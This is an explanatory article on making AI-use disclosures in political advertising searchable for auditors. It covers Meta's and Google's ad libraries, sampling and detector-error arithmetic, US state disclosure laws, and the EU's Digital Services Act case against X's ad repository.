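# Making AI disclosures queryable by auditors and not just visible to users

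## Labels, structured records and the questions auditors ask

An AI disclosure is an organisation's statement that it has used artificial intelligence, or its description of an AI system that it builds or runs. Campaigns print a line of text on an advertisement, video sites put a label under a clip, developers publish a PDF about a new model, and government departments list their systems in a register. Most of these disclosures suit a person looking at a single item. An auditor here means anyone outside the organisation who checks its claims. Auditors usually have questions about thousands of items at once, and a notice that works well for a viewer may not help much in answering them.

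In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the Republican Party's campaign arm for the US Senate, released an 85-second online ad about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas. In it, an AI-generated figure that looks and sounds like Talarico reads out posts he really wrote and adds admiring comments that there is no evidence he ever made. According to CNN's Dale in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, the words "AI GENERATED" appear in small text in the bottom right corner for about three seconds, then in smaller and fainter text for more than a minute, then slightly larger for the final five seconds. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who specialises in digital forensics, did not notice the words when he first watched the ad.

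A bigger font would have helped viewers, but not someone trying to find out how many AI-made ads ran in the 2026 midterm elections, who paid for them, and how many carried no notice. No federal rule covers AI in political messaging (Reuters, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, 2026), so no federal office collects these figures.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks election advertising, has come closest to an answer. In May 2026, its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* listed 33 AI-made ads, 48% of them with a disclaimer. By September, the list in its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had grown to at least 164 ads and just under $80 million of spending, and 69% of the ads had no disclaimer. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the group's count to 11 October: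 220 ads, more than 70% of them undeclared, with Republican campaigns and committees behind 81%. The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a final total from the journalism institute Poynter.

The Wesleyan Media Project found these ads by following news reports about AI ads, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and having its own staff watch for AI visuals. It calls the result an undercount, so the 69% is a share of only the ads it found. Searching for disclaimers finds declared ads, and news coverage leads to notorious ones, but both will probably miss an AI-made handshake that replaces stock footage. The true share of undeclared ads is probably higher, since they are harder to spot, but the method can't show by how much.

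### Forms of disclosure and kinds of auditor

The text in the corner of the NRSC ad is a label, meaning a notice that a person sees while looking at content or using a system. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, uses "content labeling" in much the same sense in *AI Output Disclosures* (2024). It applies the term only when somebody has already established where the content came from, for instance because the uploader declared it.

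A structured record holds a disclosure as named fields with defined values, so that software can read it without interpreting prose. The published list of fields, with the values each may take, is the schema. For political ads a small schema, filled in for one invented ad, could look like this:

| Field | Permitted values | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ad identifier | a number, never reused | 4471 |
| Payer | registered name | Example County Committee |
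| Dates shown | first day, last day | 1 to 14 September 2026 |
| Amount spent | whole dollars | 12,500 |
| AI used | yes, no, not declared | not declared |
| Content | stored copy of the ad | 30-second video |

A repository is a maintained collection of records that outsiders can search. An API (application programming interface) lets a program send queries and receive records. Google, Facebook and Twitter opened public repositories of the political ads on their services in 2018. *Platform ad archives* (2019) notes that researchers had already found the contents incomplete or unreliable.

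Some disclosures accompany the content. A provenance manifest is a digitally signed record of a media file's origin and edits, attached to the file. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content that a matching detector can find, although NTIA cautions that detectors, especially for text, may give only a statistical score. Model cards and system cards are documents in which a developer describes a model or a deployed system, including its tests and limits.

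The people who check these disclosures have unequal powers. A regulator can open a formal investigation, but often starts from a single candidate or complaint. OPB (2026) reported that Oregon's Secretary of State is investigating whether one congressional candidate broke the state's disclosure law with a series of social media videos. An audit firm works for a client who provides access to its records, and it follows professional rules. *AS 2315*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets the sampling rules for auditors of US listed companies. Researchers and journalists mostly have to rely on public information.

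### Lookup queries and population queries

In June 2026, *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) examined a batch of AI-made ads from the conservative group Citizens for Sanity. Meta's public Ad Library showed that the ads had appeared on Facebook screens roughly 1.4 million times. The library worked well for this lookup query, which is a question about items already identified.

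A population query is a question about a whole collection, such as which ads advertisers declared to be AI-made last month, or what share of all AI-made ads they declared. Tuquero's lookup could not have answered either question, because it began with ads the reporter already knew about. More lookups of the same kind would not help, because they would still miss every ad that nobody had noticed.

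A lookup that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The ad may contain no AI content, the advertiser may not have disclosed it, or someone may have removed the information before it reached the database. More generally, NTIA notes that missing provenance data does not necessarily support any conclusion about where content came from.

Financial auditors face the same difficulty when they suspect that a company has left sales out of its accounts, because sampling the recorded sales can't reveal the missing ones. PCAOB guidance is to sample from a source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents, and check which shipments were never recorded as sales. An auditor of AI disclosures likewise needs a sampling frame, which is a full list of disclosed and undisclosed items from which to draw a fair sample. With one, the auditor can answer a query about the whole population by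 looking up a few hundred randomly chosen items.

Making a disclosure machine-readable does not by itself give auditors a sampling frame, which is a list of the files they could check. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, reports that by June 2026 more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media that apply to political ads. Some of these states, including Colorado and Washington, require a label in the file's metadata as well as one that the audience can see or hear. A program can read the metadata label instantly, but only after someone has found the file.

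### Six properties of an auditable disclosure

In 2019, shortly before Facebook opened its political ad archive to queries through an API, Mozilla and ten independent researchers published five guidelines for such APIs. Mozilla's *Facebook and Google* (2019) called for comprehensive content, specified information about each ad, tools suited to research, historical data and public access. Much of this list applies to AI disclosures of any kind. Regrouped, and with one addition, it gives six properties: defined fields, complete coverage, stable identifiers, retention over time, access for outsiders, and a way to check whether the disclosures are true.

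Defined fields come first because auditors need them to count disclosures. The NRSC wrote "AI GENERATED" on its ad. A Texas campaign ad for Ken Paxton ended with small print calling some of its AI video satire. YouTube's label, "Altered or synthetic content", covers sound or visuals "significantly edited or digitally generated" (The Texas Tribune, 2026), so it does not separate AI from heavy conventional editing. A program cannot reliably count labels that vary this much, but it could count a yes-or-no field. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) found no such field in the political ad data they exported.

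A repository has complete coverage when it holds every item within its stated scope, including items whose makers declared nothing. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes an ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, that uses AI-made images of two opponents. The ad names the campaign as payer in small text but does not mention AI, although a New York law requires it to. A library limited to declared AI ads would omit this one, so its records would show full compliance.

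Stable identifiers let an auditor count each ad once and recognise it again later. Facebook's 2019 ad archive API gave ads no unique identifier, allowed searches only by keyword and offered no bulk download. If one researcher searched for "border" and another for "immigration", they would have struggled to tell how many ads appeared in both sets of results. Mozilla's *Facebook’s Ad Archive API is Inadequate* concluded that nobody could determine whether the archive was comprehensive.

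Retention matters because audits often happen after ads have stopped running. New York's Democrats complained about the Blakeman campaign to the state Board of Elections in August 2026, and such a dispute can outlast the campaign. If a library has dropped the ads by then, auditors cannot check the finding or compare elections. The Mozilla letter asked for ten years of ad history, and Facebook promised seven.

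Access for outsiders covers who may send queries, how fast the records arrive and what the recipient may do with them. The Mozilla group wanted researchers to be able to download a week's data in under 12 hours and to be free to share it. Mozilla estimated that Facebook's search rate limits, combined with the API's other restrictions, meant evaluating the ads in one region could take months.

The addition is a way to check whether records are true, which none of the five guidelines directly asked for. A record can be complete and tidy but still false, because the advertiser usually fills it in. To test an entry of "no" under "AI used", an auditor needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a stored copy of the video or an invoice from the studio that made it. Auditors also need outside evidence to check the payer's name. Mozilla's *X's transparency tools 'an utter disappointment'* reports that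 when Mozilla and its partner CheckFirst tested the ad repositories of a dozen large services, they found it was often unclear who was behind an ad.

### A worked example

Suppose a library holds 10,000 political ads, and 600 of them are labeled as AI-made. An auditor wants to know the disclosure rate, which is the share of all AI-made ads in the library that advertisers declared.

The auditor filters on the label field, which splits the library into 600 labelled and 9,400 unlabelled ads, and then draws 400 of the unlabelled ones at random. Close inspection shows that 20 of the 400 contain AI-made material. The rest is arithmetic:

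- Share of AI-made ads in the sample: 20 / 400 = 5%
- Undeclared AI-made ads in the library: 5% × 9,400 = 470
- Disclosure rate: 600 / (600 + 470) = 56%

Financial auditors extrapolate from samples in the same way. In the PCAOB's illustration, an auditor samples 50 of 1,000 items, finds $3,000 of overstatement, and projects $60,000 of overstatement across all 1,000.

Another random sample of 400 could easily have turned up 15 or 26 AI-made ads instead of 20. The standard error of the 5% estimate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from 2.9% to 7.1%. That means between 270 and 670 undeclared ads, and a disclosure rate between 69% and 47%. The auditor can be fairly confident that many AI-made ads went undeclared, but cannot tell whether advertisers declared more than half of them.

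That range reflects only chance in which ads were sampled. The calculation also assumes perfect detection, but Farid thought that most people would not immediately recognise the Talarico video as fake, and the Wesleyan Media Project says it is hard to know definitively whether AI was used in many ads. If the inspectors catch only half of the AI-made ads, the true number of undeclared ads is 940 and the disclosure rate falls to 39%, well outside the range. If they catch them all but also wrongly flag 2% of ordinary ads, the rate rises to about 68%. A larger sample would not correct either error. PCAOB guidance calls this nonsampling risk, and notes that an auditor who fails to recognise misstatements would still miss them after examining every item.

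The labels also have to be correct. If 60 of the 600 labels are on ads with no AI in them, the rate drops to 53%. An auditor can test for this with little extra work by drawing a second sample from the labelled ads.

If the library has no label field and the notice exists only as text on the screen, the auditor cannot separate the 600 labelled ads from the 9,400 unlabelled ones without opening all 10,000. The auditor can instead draw 400 ads from the entire library and check each one for both AI use and a label. On the same figures, the sample would contain about 24 labelled ads and 19 undeclared ones. The estimate is still 56%, but the range widens to roughly 41% to 71%, and restoring the original precision takes about 750 inspections instead of 400.

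The auditor is worse off if the library keeps the label field but withholds the full list, for example by allowing only keyword searches. The random draw then fails because an ad that matches none of the auditor's keywords can't be selected. The 5% describes only the ads that the keywords matched, so the auditor can't justify multiplying it by 9,400, and may not even know the 9,400 figure.

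## AI labels on political ads at Meta and Google

During the 2024 US election, a team at New York University tried to collect examples of AI in political campaigning but had no label field to search. Two of the university's research centres built the AI Political Archive with the American Association of Political Consultants, the largest organisation in that trade. They hoped to get material directly from the campaigns that made it, especially in state and county races that the national press rarely covers.

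The consultants sent very little. Brennen and colleagues, whose team built the archive, suspect that consultants did not want to admit using a technology that voters mostly view unfavorably. Research assistants did most of the collecting. They searched political ads in Meta's Ad Library, which covers Facebook and Instagram, and in Google's Ads Transparency Center for a small grey line that read "digitally created". The team also tried exporting the ads and searching the files for the label, but the exported files did not include it.

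The final archive had 71 examples. National media had already covered many of them, though the assistants also found lesser-known cases, such as a congressional candidate who used AI to lay different scenes over a video. Three other groups that tracked AI in elections each had fewer than 100 examples. A team at Purdue University collected just under 500, but its collection went back to 2017 and included posts by ordinary users.

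These totals mostly measure how much a few people can find by hand. Brennen and colleagues concluded that nobody had enough data to say whether AI had mattered in 2024. They proposed adding a yes-or-no field to the data that platforms already publish, showing whether an ad used synthetic content. Auditors could then sample the ads that nobody had declared, though the field itself would not reveal which of those ads used synthetic content.

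The case for a queryable field for AI disclosures gets stronger as the ad libraries grow. Meta (2026) reported that its Ad Library had more than 18 million US entries in February 2026. Reading all of them at ten seconds each would take more than 50,000 hours.

### From checkbox to export at Meta

According to Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, political advertisers must declare photorealistic images or video, and realistic audio, that they created or edited with generative AI tools from a company other than Meta. The rule applies only if the material depicts something untrue, such as a real person saying words they never said, a realistic person who does not exist, or an event that did not happen. An AI-drawn cartoon or an AI-written script needs no declaration. When Meta first announced the rule, it also exempted edits that don't affect the ad's claim, such as cropping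 and colour correction (Adgully's *Meta asks advertisers to disclose*). If Meta decides that an advertiser failed to make a required declaration, it rejects the ad, and it may penalise repeat offenders.

Meta's disclosure rule for political ads used to cover media that was "digitally created or altered" by any means. Meta narrowed it to third-party generative AI in the same revision that announced automated detection from June 2026. A face swapped in by hand with ordinary editing software needed a declaration under the old wording, but apparently doesn't now. Declaration counts from 2024 and late 2026 therefore aren't directly comparable, because they cover different ranges of media.

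Advertisers who place ads through software must make the declaration in a structured field called `authorization_category`. An ordinary political ad gets the value `POLITICAL`. Since 9 January 2024, a political ad with digitally created or altered media gets `POLITICAL_WITH_DIGITALLY_CREATED_MEDIA` instead, according to Meta's *Ad Creative*. Meta was therefore collecting the yes-or-no answer that the NYU team wanted, in machine-readable form, ten months before the 2024 election.

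Meta then turns the answer into a written notice for people to read, which it adds to the ad and to the ad's page in the library, where the NYU assistants found the grey line.

Meta's official data feed does not include AI disclosures. Meta's *Archived Ad* lists the fields that a program can retrieve about each ad in the library. As of August 2026, version 26.0 of the API had 28 fields, including the ad's text, dates, payer, spending, languages, and audience by age and region, but none concerned AI. Version 25.0, current in May, had the same 28 fields, so Meta did not add one for AI when it began detecting AI in June.

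Programs can't filter ads by AI use either. As of May 2026, the search options in Meta's *Ad Library API* could limit results to videos or to memes, but not to ads with an AI declaration. Meta also offers researchers a more detailed dataset on how advertisers targeted their ads, including whether they aimed at people interested in wine or golf, but none of the columns listed in its *Table schema* as of June 2026 recorded AI use. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), which runs to 5 November, mentions no change to AI disclosure, but it covers the tools for advertisers rather than the library, so it is weak evidence about whether the library changed in the last months of the year.

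People without programming skills can download search results as a spreadsheet, but Brennen and colleagues found no AI column in it. Bellingcat's *What Meta's Ad Library Shows About Harris and Trump's Campaigns* (2024) found that each Facebook account could download only three of these spreadsheets a day.

Meta may already be sending the missing value to anyone who opens the library in a browser. Two commercial tools that copy records from the library, Apify's *Facebook & Instagram Ad Library Scraper (Meta)* and Apify's *Meta Ad Library Scraper*, list an output called `contains_digital_created_media`. These descriptions come from the tools' sellers, not Meta, so they are weak evidence. If they are accurate, though, Meta could publish the field officially with very little work. An auditor could use a scraper in the meantime, but it might stop working whenever Meta rebuilds the page.

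A keyword search is a partial workaround. Meta's search covers words in images and speech in videos as well as the ad's text, so searching for "AI generated" should find ads in which the campaign printed or spoke those words. It would also return ads about AI policy and would probably miss ads whose only notice is the one Meta added.

Even with an AI field, auditors could overcount ads and would know spending only roughly. When an advertiser edits an ad, Meta stores the new version under a new identifier, so one video can produce several entries. Meta also gives spending only in ranges. If an auditor found 200 declared ads in the $1,000 to $5,000 range, their total cost could be between $200,000 and $1 million.

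Sampling the undeclared ads would also be awkward. The API searches by keyword or by the identifiers of up to ten Facebook pages at a time. An auditor could start from a list of candidates' pages, but campaigns also run ads from other pages. Bellingcat cites a CNN report that the Harris campaign spent $11 million on ads from an obscure page called "The Daily Scroll". The auditor would then need to open the sampled ads one by one, because Meta provides a link to each ad but no batch download.

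### Detected AI and the "About this ad" menu

Since 1 June 2026 Meta has also scanned ads for signs of other companies' AI tools. When it finds some, it puts an "AI info" label in "About this ad", a panel that viewers open from the ad's three-dot menu. The advertiser doesn't have to do anything. Jon Loomer's *AI Disclosure Checkbox, ChatGPT Attribution, and More*, written for Meta advertisers, calls the label virtually impossible to find and predicts that nobody will go through the steps.

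Meta separately labels ads made with its own AI tools. That label is in the menu too, unless the image contains a photorealistic AI-made person, when it appears next to the word "Sponsored". Meta still states on a help page that ads made with third-party tools get no AI info, which contradicts the June policy. A viewer who opens the menu and finds no label therefore can't be sure the ad was made without AI.

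Meta's scan for AI editing could be more useful to auditors than the label, because it also checks ads whose advertisers declared no AI use. Meta already stores both the advertiser's declaration and its own finding on whether an ad is political. The field `authorization_category` holds what the advertiser declared, and `effective_authorization_category` holds the status after Meta's systems have checked. If Meta published the same pair for AI, outsiders could count the ads in which Meta detected AI and the advertiser had declared none. Some of those advertisers would have broken no rule, since Meta scans for any AI editing but requires declarations only for realistic, untrue depictions. Auditors could still use the list to decide which ads to examine first.

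### Google's labels and its dataset

Election advertisers on Google must declare AI-made or otherwise manipulated material if it matters to what the ad claims. They tick a box headed "Altered or synthetic content" in the campaign settings, and for some ad formats they must also put a prominent notice in the ad itself (Google's *AI Transparency in ads*). Because the box applies to the whole campaign, a tick may not show which of several ads contains the declared material.

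In July 2026, Google added an AI label setting for all advertisers to help them comply with rules in the European Union, India and New York. Google tells election advertisers to keep using the older box as well (*Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)*, 2026). Viewers in some countries can open the menu on an ad and choose "How this ad was made" to see whether AI was used. Google also embeds machine-readable marks in images and videos made with its own ad tools, including a signed record that follows the C2PA standard.

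Google's data on election ads is easier to query than Meta's. Google offers the whole dataset through BigQuery, which lets users search large tables with SQL, as well as on a web page. An auditor can list every ad in BigQuery without guessing keywords, so the table can serve as a sampling frame for the election ads Google has identified. According to Google Cloud, the web page has filters for advertiser, candidate, location, format and date, but none for AI. PPC Land's *Google adds political ads to Transparency Center* lists four kinds of information in the library (payer, places, spending with views, and the ad itself), none of which is AI use. Neither description is a full list of columns from 2026, so whether auditors can query AI labels is less certain for Google than for Meta. The API for YouTube, which Google owns, carries no labels for AI-generated content, according to *YouTube*,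 a review of data access by the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ.

| Where the declaration appears | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser's form | A set value in a named field | A checkbox in the campaign settings |
| The ad | A notice | "How this ad was made", plus a notice in some formats |
| Library page | A line of text | A line of text (2024) |
| Official data | No field (August 2026) | No field in the 2024 exports or in published descriptions |

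Researchers make up for missing fields by labelling ads themselves. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cross-Platform Election Advertising Transparency Initiative (CREATIVE) Research Published*, co-director Erika Franklin Fowler calls this work time-consuming and expensive, and blames inconsistencies between the platforms' ad libraries.

### Looking for AI without the platforms' help

If platforms won't release their declarations, an auditor can try to detect AI directly. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) did this at the University of Washington in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*. They listed 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office from 2023 to 2025 and collected the candidates' websites, X posts and campaign emails that they could find. They left out paid ads and all video, so their results complement the ad libraries but would not include something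 like the Talarico deepfake.

Pangram, a commercial AI detector, checked the texts, and a passage counted as AI if Pangram labelled it "AI" or "Mixed". GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, was prompted to classify each image as AI-made or not. The detectors flagged 7.6% of 29,996 texts and 6.1% of 104,562 images. The share of texts flagged was 8.2% on X, 7.5% on websites and 3.7% in emails.

The researchers also scored each candidate from 0 to 1 for the amount of AI in their material. The score combines the average AI rating of the candidate's texts, with longer texts counting for more, and the share of their images that the model flagged. These two parts are weighted by the number of texts and images. For example, a candidate with 10 texts averaging 0.05 and 90 images, 9 of them flagged, scores 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.095.

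Scores rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and for both chambers of state legislatures. The House average more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.135, but only 12 House candidates ran in 2025, all in special elections. Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers, a difference of only 0.014 on the full scale.

The researchers found almost no disclosures. A search of the website text found one statement that a site contained AI-made content, but it didn't identify which content. Two of the researchers then read 505 randomly chosen X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure by the candidate or the platform. Candidates may have good reason not to disclose AI use. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment in which voters who saw an AI disclosure rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy.

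### How many of the flagged images were AI?

The researchers tested their image detector, GPT-5.4-mini, on 340 images from an earlier study of X posts about the 2024 presidential election. Half had been labeled AI-made in that study and half had not. The detector's results matched those labels 78.3% of the time. It missed AI in 16.5% of all the images and wrongly flagged another 5.2%.

Both error figures are shares of all 340 images. The 5.2% is about 18 images, so the detector wrongly flagged about 10% of the 170 images without AI. It missed about 56 of the 170 AI images, or a third. Gueorguieva and colleagues consider the detector conservative because it missed more images than it wrongly flagged. That is true when half the images are AI, but when the vast majority are ordinary photographs, the detector has far more chances to flag one by mistake.

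The correction takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be the true share of AI images, *s* the share of AI images that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other images that it wrongly flags. Then:

- Share flagged = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*
- True share: *p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the detector catches 67% of AI-made images (*s*) and wrongly flags 10.4% of the others (*f*), a 6.1% flag rate implies that about −8% of the images were AI-made, which is impossible. At that false-positive rate, the detector would have flagged nearly 10,900 of the 104,562 images even if none were AI-made, but it flagged about 6,400.

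The detector must therefore have made fewer false alarms on campaign images than in the test. Luck in the test probably explains only part of the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 6% to 15%. Candidates' photos of rallies and handshakes may simply be easier to recognise as real than the images in the earlier study. But nobody measured the error rate on campaign images, and the estimate depends heavily on it. The table keeps *s* at 67% and varies only the false positive rate:

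| False positive rate | True share of AI images | AI posts among the 505 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% | 505 |
| 2% | 6.3% | about 350 |
| 4% | 3.3% | about 185 |
| 6% | 0.2% | about 9 |

The study describes its figures as a lower bound on actual AI use, which holds for images only if false positives are rare. The disclosure result is less sensitive to false positives. Finding no disclosure in 185 AI-made posts would still mean that disclosure was very unusual, though finding none in only nine would tell us little.

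The text figure is also more reliable, because independent evaluations found that Pangram rarely flags human writing. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, those errors would account for at most 300 of the roughly 2,280 texts it flagged.

An auditor could measure the image detector's errors fairly easily. Campaign photos from before about 2020 contain almost no AI-generated content, so running the detector on a few thousand of them would give its false positive rate for such photos. Running it on declared AI ads could show what share of real campaign AI it catches. But the auditor would need the disclosure field that Meta and Google leave out to find those ads, so detection works better with disclosure data than as a replacement for it.

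### What state laws add

Gueorguieva and colleagues counted 26 states that had passed laws on AI in elections by the end of 2025. Texas and Minnesota prohibit certain content, and the other 24 require disclosure. By their reading, 17 of the 26 laws explicitly apply only to deceptive content. Sixteen apply only during a set period, most often the 90 days before an election. Many of the 505 unlabelled posts may therefore have been legal. A platform could publish each ad's date and state as fields, but a person would still have to judge whether the ad is deceptive, even if the platform added a yes-or-no field for AI use.

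The researchers compared candidates' AI scores before and after each state's law took effect, allowing for changes elsewhere in the same year. Across all offices, they found no clear difference. Federal candidates used somewhat less AI under a law (−0.035 on the study's transformed scale, 95% confidence interval −0.064 to −0.005), while state candidates and the 144 municipal candidates showed no detectable change. One significant result among several comparisons is modest evidence, and the researchers warn against concluding that the laws caused it. Most of these laws require campaigns to label AI rather than use less of it, so a campaign could comply fully without changing its score.

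A few states require disclosures in a file's metadata, which are more useful to an auditor than a visible label. Colorado's 2024 law requires the metadata in an AI-generated deepfake to identify the tool used and the date and time of creation. The penalty for a violation in a paid ad is at least 10% of what the advertiser spent promoting it. An auditor who has the file could use the metadata to check the campaign's account of how it made the ad. But neither Meta's nor Google's ad library lets users search by metadata, and Gueorguieva and colleagues expect that collecting it across many campaigns would take enforcement agencies considerable technical effort.

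Washington State's Public Disclosure Commission requires candidates and committees that spend money on ads with synthetic media to report the vendors, the amounts paid and information about the target audience. Auditors could compare these reports, which come from outside the platform, with the platform's AI labels and investigate any payment for a synthetic video that has no matching label.

Spending records elsewhere are much less complete. Gueorguieva and colleagues searched federal campaign reports and those of four states, including Washington, and found 129 candidates in their dataset who had reported spending on AI tools. Most had paid for outreach or office software, and only four had bought tools that can generate images or other media. The detectors found no AI content from about half of the 129. A campaign that uses a free image generator has no spending to report, and one that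 hires a design firm may not know that the firm used AI.

Washington's more detailed rule should allow a better comparison, at least for ads. But Facebook and Instagram should have no relevant ads to compare, because Meta bans ads about Washington's state and local elections.

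## The EU's advertising repositories and the case against X

In the United States, Meta and Google largely decide for themselves what their ad libraries contain. But in the European Union, Article 39 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the biggest platforms to keep a public repository of all the ads they show, political or not. The requirement covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It took effect for the first of them, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, in August 2023.

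### What Article 39 requires

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which found X in breach of Article 39, quotes the list of information that a repository must contain. If a platform fills in every item and makes it searchable, an auditor can ask questions like these:

| Required information | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Content of the ad, including the product and subject | Which ads mention a given candidate? |
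| Who the ad is for, and who paid if that is someone else | Which advertisers have the same funder? |
| Dates shown | How many ads ran in the week before a vote? |
| Groups targeted or excluded | Which ads went only to people over 65? |
| Commercial communications | Which influencers declared paid posts for a brand? |
| Number of people reached, with a breakdown by country for targeted groups | How many people in France saw the ad? |

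Commercial communications are posts that users declare to be paid promotion. Article 39 doesn't require any information about AI, though a platform could add a field for it.

The public must be able to search the repository by several criteria at once, and programs must be able to query it through an API. Each ad has to stay there while it runs and for one year after the platform last showed it.

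When a platform removes an ad because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, the repository should stop showing the ad's content, advertiser and payer, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the law's advertising rules. This exception keeps repositories from republishing scams, but it also leaves auditors with the least information about the ads that platforms considered worst.

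The biggest gain over a voluntary library is coverage. Until August 2023, Meta's library gave targeting and delivery information only for political ads. An archive of political ads is missing any that neither the advertiser nor Meta classed as political. With a repository of all ads, an auditor can search for candidates' names and check which results have no political label. The auditor could also inspect a random sample of those results for undeclared AI, although the sample would cover only ads that matched the search terms.

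### What was wrong with X's repository

X's repository did not allow this kind of search. Users had to enter an advertiser's X account, one EU country and a range of dates for every search. They could therefore run lookup queries about a known advertiser, but not population queries. They could not search by subject, payer or target audience, or look for a campaign whose backers were unknown.

X's repository was also slow. The European Commission found that every report took three minutes and 20 seconds to arrive, even if it was empty. The user's browser sent X a request every two seconds to check whether the report was ready, and X released it only after the hundredth request. When the Commission's technical staff sent the 100 requests in quick succession, they got the same reports in about 15 seconds each. At the normal speed, an auditor who wanted the ads of 1,000 advertisers in all 27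 EU countries would need 27,000 reports, which would take about 62 days to fetch one at a time.

Each report was a spreadsheet file with nine columns, including the dates, the targeted groups and the reach. X gave a link to a post instead of the ad's content. The advertiser could delete or edit that post at any time, and X's terms prohibited researchers from scraping a copy first. A separate file of commercial communications had at least 161 million entries and took up 13 gigabytes, too much for ordinary spreadsheet software. Each entry appeared at least 57 times, so the file probably held fewer than three million distinct entries.

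The API didn't work at all in the Commission's tests. It returned an error message that pointed users to paid subscriptions, and it returned the same error even with a subscription costing $100 a month. X blamed a bug that it said it had fixed in July 2024, but the API failed again when the Commission tried it in February 2025.

X argued that the law was vague and that the European Commission had never published guidance on it. X also argued that a search by advertiser, country and date already used several criteria. The Commission replied that users must be able to search by the information that Article 39 lists, because the repository exists to let outsiders find risky ads. It made an exception for commercial communications, which it decided were unsuited to this kind of search.

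X also said that storing the ads themselves would take disproportionate resources, and that advertisers had a right to delete their posts. Neither argument is very convincing, because X already stores the ads to show them, and the one-year rule would achieve little if dishonest advertisers could escape it by deleting their posts.

X had a better case on file format. It argued that spreadsheet files suit data analysis, while the Commission objected that members of the public need extra software to open them. Most auditors would rather have a file than a web page, but X's files were a problem for them because each one covered a single advertiser in a single country.

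X's last defence was that independent auditors, whom the DSA requires it to hire every year, had concluded in 2024 that the repository complied. The same auditors had also reported that they couldn't get the API to work and that the search output was too difficult for the average user. Their favourable conclusion is hard to reconcile with these findings, and the Commission gave it little weight.

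### The fine, the action plan and the court case

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Only €35 million of this was for the ad repository. Another €45 million was for blue checkmarks that led users to believe X had meaningfully checked who was behind an account, and €40 million was for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission made Elon Musk personally liable for the fine, together with three of the companies he controls.

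The Commission had also investigated TikTok's ad library. It closed that case without a fine because TikTok agreed to change the library, according to *X fined €120m for breaches of EU Digital Services Act* by the law firm Slaughter and May.

The full decision against X became public only when the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026. The Commission published it in May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, points out that researchers could reproduce most of the evidence without confidential information. This includes the repository findings, since anyone with a browser could have timed the delay.

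In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its repository. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised better search, faster responses, more information about each ad and API access. ANCOM, Romania's communications regulator, adds that users will be able to search by an ad's content and targeting and see the results on screen. Neither summary mentions a field for AI.

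In an opinion of 15 June, the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators responsible for the DSA, found the plan's proposed changes partially adequate but the arrangements for auditing them inadequate. The European Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

X has six months, until January 2027, to make the changes, and must then submit an independent audit. According to ANCOM, the audit report is due six months after the changes, so the results may not arrive until July 2027, almost four years after X's duty began. The Board had good reason to focus on the audit, because X's 2024 auditors approved a repository whose API they couldn't use.

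X is trying to have the decision annulled. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases filed on 16 February 2026, one by X's operating and holding companies, one by X.AI Holdings and one by Musk. In September, the US Justice Department applied to support X at the EU's General Court, arguing that the Commission was exceeding its jurisdiction. The Commission said it was ready to defend the fine (ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026)).

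### Testing whether a repository is complete

Testing whether a repository is complete requires a separate record of ads that people saw. Paul Bouchaud of the Institut des Systèmes Complexes in Paris ran such a test on X in a May 2024 study that the European Commission used as evidence. Bouchaud had records of 31,362 ads that X showed to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024. He checked only two smaller sets because X's search tool was slow and its API was broken.

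The first was a random sample of 250 ads, of which 58% were in the repository. The second was a set of 12,175 ads from 20 of the 200 largest advertisers in France. One of those advertisers was missing from the repository. Bouchaud excluded its ads and found 5,768 of the remaining 11,045 (52.2%) in the repository. Including the missing advertiser's ads would lower the figure to 47.4%.

X objected that 250 ads was a very limited sample. It is large enough to show a serious gap, because the 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 64% if ads went missing independently. The interval should be somewhat wider, since ads from the same advertiser tend to go missing together. A stronger objection is that the 151 people may not be typical of X's users in France, let alone in the EU, so the exact percentage may not apply more widely.

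Bouchaud attributed the gaps largely to ads from accounts that had been suspended or deleted. Fraudulent advertisers are probably more likely than others to lose their accounts, so a sample drawn from the repository would make X's advertising look less fraudulent than it was.

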